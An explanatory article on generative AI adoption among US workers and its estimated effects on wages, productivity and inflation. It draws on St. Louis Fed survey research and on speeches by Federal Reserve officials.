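AI use rises with education, as computer use did in the 1980s. In one national survey that ran from December 2024 to March 2026, close to 50% of workers with graduate degrees used AI, about twice the share among workers without a college degree.

The spread of computers in the 1980s is an encouraging precedent for occupations that adopt AI early. In the same presentation, Bick and colleagues compared the share of workers in each occupation who used a computer in 1984 with changes in the occupation's wages and employment between 1982 and 1990. When an occupation's computer use was 10 percentage points higher, its hourly wages grew about 1% more, its share of employment about 2% more, and its total wage bill about 3% more.

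Computer use accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in wage growth and a tenth of the variation in employment growth. Some of that may have had little to do with computers, because demand for educated workers was also rising in the 1980s for other reasons, and these workers were more likely to use computers at work.

Bick drew on this history in his October 2025 interview with the St. Louis Fed, calling PC adoption "a good reference point" and saying that the industries that adopted PCs early also had the largest wage growth. He was more cautious about individual workers, noting that machines had eliminated whole occupations, such as switchboard operators and typists, and that people who have to start a new career may take large pay cuts.

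He also pointed out that people have become richer and worked less since the industrial revolution. The joint papers don't estimate whether AI is having the same effect. The wage model holds each person's working time fixed, and the industry tests look at employment, not hours per worker. The joint work does show that occupations with more computers in 1984 later did better, and that a similar pattern for AI is plausible under the model's assumptions.

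In his own interview, Ozkan said AI might differ from computers because it can do many of the tasks that used to justify educated workers' higher pay. These workers had an advantage in learning to use computers, and they may have one again with AI. Anthropic found that workers in the most exposed occupations tend to be better educated and better paid. If AI replaces much of their work, it could reduce inequality by lowering pay at the top.

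### Who gains within a job

Experiments suggest that AI can narrow gaps between people doing the same work. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues review studies of productivity gains, and all but the one on radiologists found that less experienced or less skilled workers tended to improve more. But in the Kenyan business study, AI helped strong entrepreneurs and hurt weak ones, which suggests that people also need judgment to use its advice well.

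Even if beginners gain the most from AI, inequality across the whole economy could still rise. Most experiments measure what happens when people get AI, but in ordinary workplaces many people don't use it. An AI assistant that helps new lawyers catch up with senior ones doesn't help cleaners. It may not help the new lawyers either if their firm decides it needs fewer of them.

Education makes less difference to AI use among people who do the same tasks. Bick and colleagues found in their 2026 paper on tasks that demographics explain very little of the variation in AI use beyond what the task explains. Much of the education gap in AI use therefore probably comes from the kinds of jobs that people with degrees have.

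Groups can still differ meaningfully in AI use when demographics explain little of the variation. If 15% of one group and 25% of an equally large second group used AI for a task, group membership would explain less than 2% of the variation, even though the second group was two-thirds more likely to use it. The result shows only that demographics are a poor guide to any one person's AI use.

Employers may have more influence on who uses AI. Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those whose employer encouraged AI use had adopted it, compared with 10% of the rest, according to *Mind the Gap*. The employers that encouraged AI use may already have had keener staff. But if encouragement causes much of the difference, AI could widen the gap between people with similar skills who work for different firms.

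### Clerical workers use AI much less than predicted

The exposure scores are furthest off for clerical work. Based on one of the better scores, Bick and colleagues would expect 54% of receptionists and information clerks to use AI, but only 7.6% do.

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
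| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |

The paper suggests several reasons. These workers may have more limited technology skills or little incentive to experiment. Their work often follows a fixed procedure, and much of it involves confidential information that they may not be allowed to give to a chatbot.

If these barriers explain the gap, better training and approved tools could let clerical workers share in the time savings. But low use can also mean that employers, rather than workers, will decide how to use AI. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast interview quoted by CFO Dive that the company had cut its customer service staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 after AI agents began handling conversations. A spokesperson said Salesforce had moved hundreds of employees to other areas.

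The adoption survey would largely miss a change like this.

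## How forecasters and the Federal Reserve use the findings

To estimate AI's effect on the economy, forecasters can work out which tasks AI could speed up and assume that people will use it for them. They can also start from data on who uses AI now, for how much of their work, and how much time it saves. Bick and colleagues tried both approaches in their wage model, and one result is almost 14 times the other.

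### Two estimates from one model

| | Based on use in 2025 | Based on exposure scores |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 34.9% | 90.8% |
| Share of all work time spent using AI | 5.0% | 34.0% |
| Gain in labor productivity | 2.0% | 27.2% |

The 2025 figures come from the RPS. For the other scenario, the economists used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores as each occupation's generic share, the part of the work that AI can do. They also assumed that AI is twice as productive as a typical worker at this part. They present the result as a potential future, without a date.

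Most of the 27.2% follows from one line of arithmetic. In the model, doubling a worker's productivity in a share *α* of the job multiplies total output by 2^*α*, and with a share of 34%,

2^0.34 ≈ 1.27

This relies on workers still spending 34% of their time on generic work and getting twice as much of it done. If a job instead requires the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, such as one draft and one negotiation per contract, extra drafts would be useless and the gain would be about 20%. The economists plan to estimate which case is closer to the truth.

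Three differences of similar size produce the gap between the scenarios. In the exposure scenario, 2.6 times as many workers use AI, each user spends about 37% of their time on it instead of 14% (also a factor of 2.6), and each hour of use adds about twice as much to output.

The estimate based on current use could be too low even for today's AI. In the model, if fewer than half the people in an occupation use AI, then AI is worse at generic work than the typical worker there. But in their later paper on tasks, Bick and colleagues give other reasons for not using AI, such as confidentiality rules and lack of practice. If those reasons explain the low use, use could rise a lot without any improvement in the technology.

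The exposure scenario isn't an upper limit either. Its scores describe GPT-4, and the tasks paper cites research in which the same scoring method gave notably different results for newer models.

### Why chat logs need an adoption rate

AI companies' chat logs record what people do with AI, so they might seem to offer a third way to forecast. Bick and colleagues show what is missing. If every task takes the same number of chats, their productivity formula becomes

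productivity gain = *a* × Σₜ *c*ₜ × *g*ₜ

Here *c* is a task's share of all chats, *g* is the productivity gain for people who use AI on that task, and *a* is the overall adoption rate, the share of all work for which people use AI.

In the earlier example of an economy with two tasks, people use AI for 16% of all work, and half of that is writing. The average gain on this work is 10%, so the economy gains 16% of 10%, or 1.6%. A researcher could learn from chat logs that half of AI use is writing, but couldn't calculate the 16% from them, because they contain nothing about work that people do without AI.

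Some researchers fill this gap with an assumption. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated the gain on each task from the content of chats, then calculated the total gain by assuming that everyone uses AI for every task that suits it. In the two-task economy, universal use would bring a gain of 7%. That is a reasonable estimate of what AI could add one day, but it is little help in estimating what AI adds now or how soon the rest will come.

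Even the estimates of what share of chats goes to each type of task are unreliable. OpenAI's researchers count each message separately, so a task that takes twenty prompts counts twenty times, while Anthropic's researchers count whole conversations. Across 332 types of task, the correlation between the two companies' shares is 0.38, and the correlation between Anthropic's and Microsoft's is 0.08. A forecast could therefore change considerably depending on which company's logs it used.

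### Outside forecasts

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, became the standard low estimate. Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He too started from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, but assumed that automation would within the decade be worth the cost for less than a quarter of the exposed tasks. Forecasters can therefore start from the same exposure research and predict a gain of less than 1% or of 27%, depending on what they assume about use.

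Acemoglu's figure now looks low. By November 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate was about twice as large, at 1.3%, though it was only for a potential gain.

More recent estimates vary widely. In his February speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026) cited a study by Filippucci, Gal and Schief that estimated AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, or roughly 3% to 9% over a decade. Barr added that the economy may need a boost like this just to keep productivity growth near its historical trend as the effects of older inventions fade.

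Forecasts that start from AI's future abilities can point to much faster change. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and surpassing people at virtually everything by the end of 2027. One of Barr's three scenarios is less extreme, a "jobless boom" in which AI agents replace many professional workers and unemployment becomes widespread. He judged that the research so far fitted gradual adoption better, but he didn't rule out the jobless boom. The RPS measures people's current use of AI, so it can't confirm or refute such scenarios.

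One reply is that the economy takes a long time to absorb even a very capable technology. Allwork.Space, a site that covers the workplace, quotes the view that a new technology typically takes 20 to 30 years to spread and that cutting this to three to five "would be a huge change." Firms have to retrain people and redesign their processes, and output can fall while they do it.

The opposite reply is that sufficiently capable AI might not need workers to adopt it. Bick and colleagues point out that in most economic models of automation, unlike theirs, firms rent machines that nobody explicitly "uses." If a company can hand an entire process to AI agents, its staff's enthusiasm and prompting skills no longer matter. Legal liability and confidentiality rules would still slow adoption at some companies.

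Current AI use is probably the better guide to output for the next year or so, because companies can't reorganize quickly. But forecasters who rely on it would have little warning of a sudden switch to AI that runs without a user.

### What Fed officials take from the survey

Fed officials have mostly cited the survey as evidence of how quickly AI has spread. In her July 2025 speech, *AI* (Cook, 2025), Governor Lisa Cook called it a "timely indicator" of adoption and repeated its comparison of AI's spread with the PC's. She did not draw on the survey for her views on jobs and inflation.

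Barr used only the comparison with PCs at work. He then said that the depth of adoption "remains unclear" and turned to a McKinsey survey in which most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots. For more than a year, Bick and his coauthors had already been publishing estimates of the share of work hours that involve AI. Those estimates would have helped, since they show how little of most people's work AI had reached.

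On the same day as Barr, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly gave a speech that the bank published as *The AI Moment?* (2026). In a note to the speech, she cited Bick, Blandin and Deming's November 2025 post as evidence that households and businesses had taken up AI. She didn't mention the post's 1.3% productivity estimate. For productivity, she relied on other research and concluded that most studies of the whole economy found limited evidence of an AI effect.

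Alberto Musalem, who heads the St. Louis Fed, where Bick works, went further in May 2026. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), he said the bank's own researchers had found that workers became more productive in occupations where AI use had increased. The notes cite Bick and his coauthors, though most of the coauthors work at universities.

The researchers use official figures on output per hour, which are for industries, not occupations. In the wage paper, they predicted each industry's productivity gain from its mix of occupations and compared it with actual growth. The correlation was 0.39, which is suggestive but doesn't show that lawyers or programmers became more productive, or that AI caused the growth.

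But Musalem didn't base a policy conclusion on it. He noted that growth in both labor productivity and total factor productivity had picked up since 2023, but only to near its postwar average, and that St. Louis Fed staff saw only a 25% probability that the US had entered a period of high productivity growth. Economists at the Fed's Board were similarly cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on productivity to be small so far and attributed the recent pickup to developments that began before generative AI spread.

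### Why a productivity boom might raise inflation first

The Fed cares about these findings because productivity affects inflation. If wages rise 4% and workers produce 2% more per hour, the labor cost of each product rises only about 2%, so companies have less reason to raise prices. Stronger productivity growth might therefore allow the Fed to keep inflation down with lower interest rates.

The survey suggests that AI's effect on the growth of labor costs per unit of output has been modest so far. A potential productivity gain of about 1.7% between late 2022 and spring 2026 would have slowed that growth by at most half a percentage point a year. The effect would be smaller if workers took some of the saved time as leisure or employers passed the gain on in higher wages.

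Meanwhile, AI is adding to demand. Companies are buying chips and electricity for data centers, and rising share prices make households feel richer. People who expect to earn more later may also borrow and spend now. Economists at the St. Louis Fed simulated an economy in which everyone becomes convinced that a productivity boom is coming, and found that inflation could rise before any of the gains arrived.

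Musalem explained that a lasting productivity boom could call for higher interest rates than a brief one. A brief boom mostly cuts costs. If people expect faster growth to last, they spend and invest much more in advance, which can outweigh the lower costs. Economists describe this as a rise in the neutral rate, the interest rate at which the economy is at full employment with stable inflation.

Several officials therefore doubt that AI justifies lower rates any time soon. Barr has modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity and thinks the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for cuts. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) also thought the neutral rate might be higher for now, though it could fall once the productivity gains arrive.

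Cook also warned that if AI puts people out of work while output keeps growing, the Fed may not be able to help them by cutting rates without raising inflation. Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, reports that by September Cook expected AI to keep pushing prices up in the near term and to bring modest relief within a few years.

The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, is more optimistic about inflation. According to *From AI productivity to disinflation* (Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im, 2026), he holds that AI lowers inflation structurally and could make room for lower rates. Warsh told Congress in July that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far and has made them "a bit more productive," Allwork.Space reported. He didn't mention Bick's survey in either quotation.

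Both sides can find support in the 1990s. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, suspected that computers were raising productivity before official data showed it, and the Fed held off on raising rates. Daly concludes that officials should talk to businesses and look at detailed data instead of waiting for national totals. The RPS is a good example of such data. Musalem points out that Greenspan's Fed didn't cut rates in response to productivity either. It kept its policy rate above 5% while inflation fell, partly because imports and commodities were cheap.

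Current data don't settle the matter. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concluded in August that lower inflation from AI was possible but not yet evident. It also found that weak housing investment was offsetting some of the pressure from data centers. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) found that producer prices have risen more slowly in industries with unusually strong productivity growth than in others. That supports the supply side of the argument, but inflation across the economy can still rise if customers use the money they save to buy other things.

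Bick and his coauthors take no position on interest rates in their papers. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Does Productivity Affect Inflation, Jobs and Pay?* (August 2026), an economist explains why productivity growth from generative AI could help push inflation down. The bank's catalog entry doesn't name the economist, so it doesn't show that this view is Bick's.

### Shallow use is not slow use

Journalists sometimes treat the small effects measured so far as evidence that AI is spreading slowly. Allwork.Space, for example, reported under the heading "The slow-diffusion consensus" that St. Louis Fed research had found "only a 1.1% increase" in productivity from generative AI.

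The 1.1% figure is Bick, Blandin and Deming's February 2025 estimate of the potential productivity gain from generative AI. It doesn't measure actual output or how fast the technology is spreading. Their comparison with the PC suggests that generative AI is spreading faster than the PC did.

"Widespread but shallow" doesn't support the slow-diffusion reading either, because a low level of use at one point in time can't show that growth is slow. The phrase describes how many people used AI for each task between August 2025 and May 2026, when the share of workers using it rose from 37% to 45%. However, August's drop in work use may turn out to be more than temporary.
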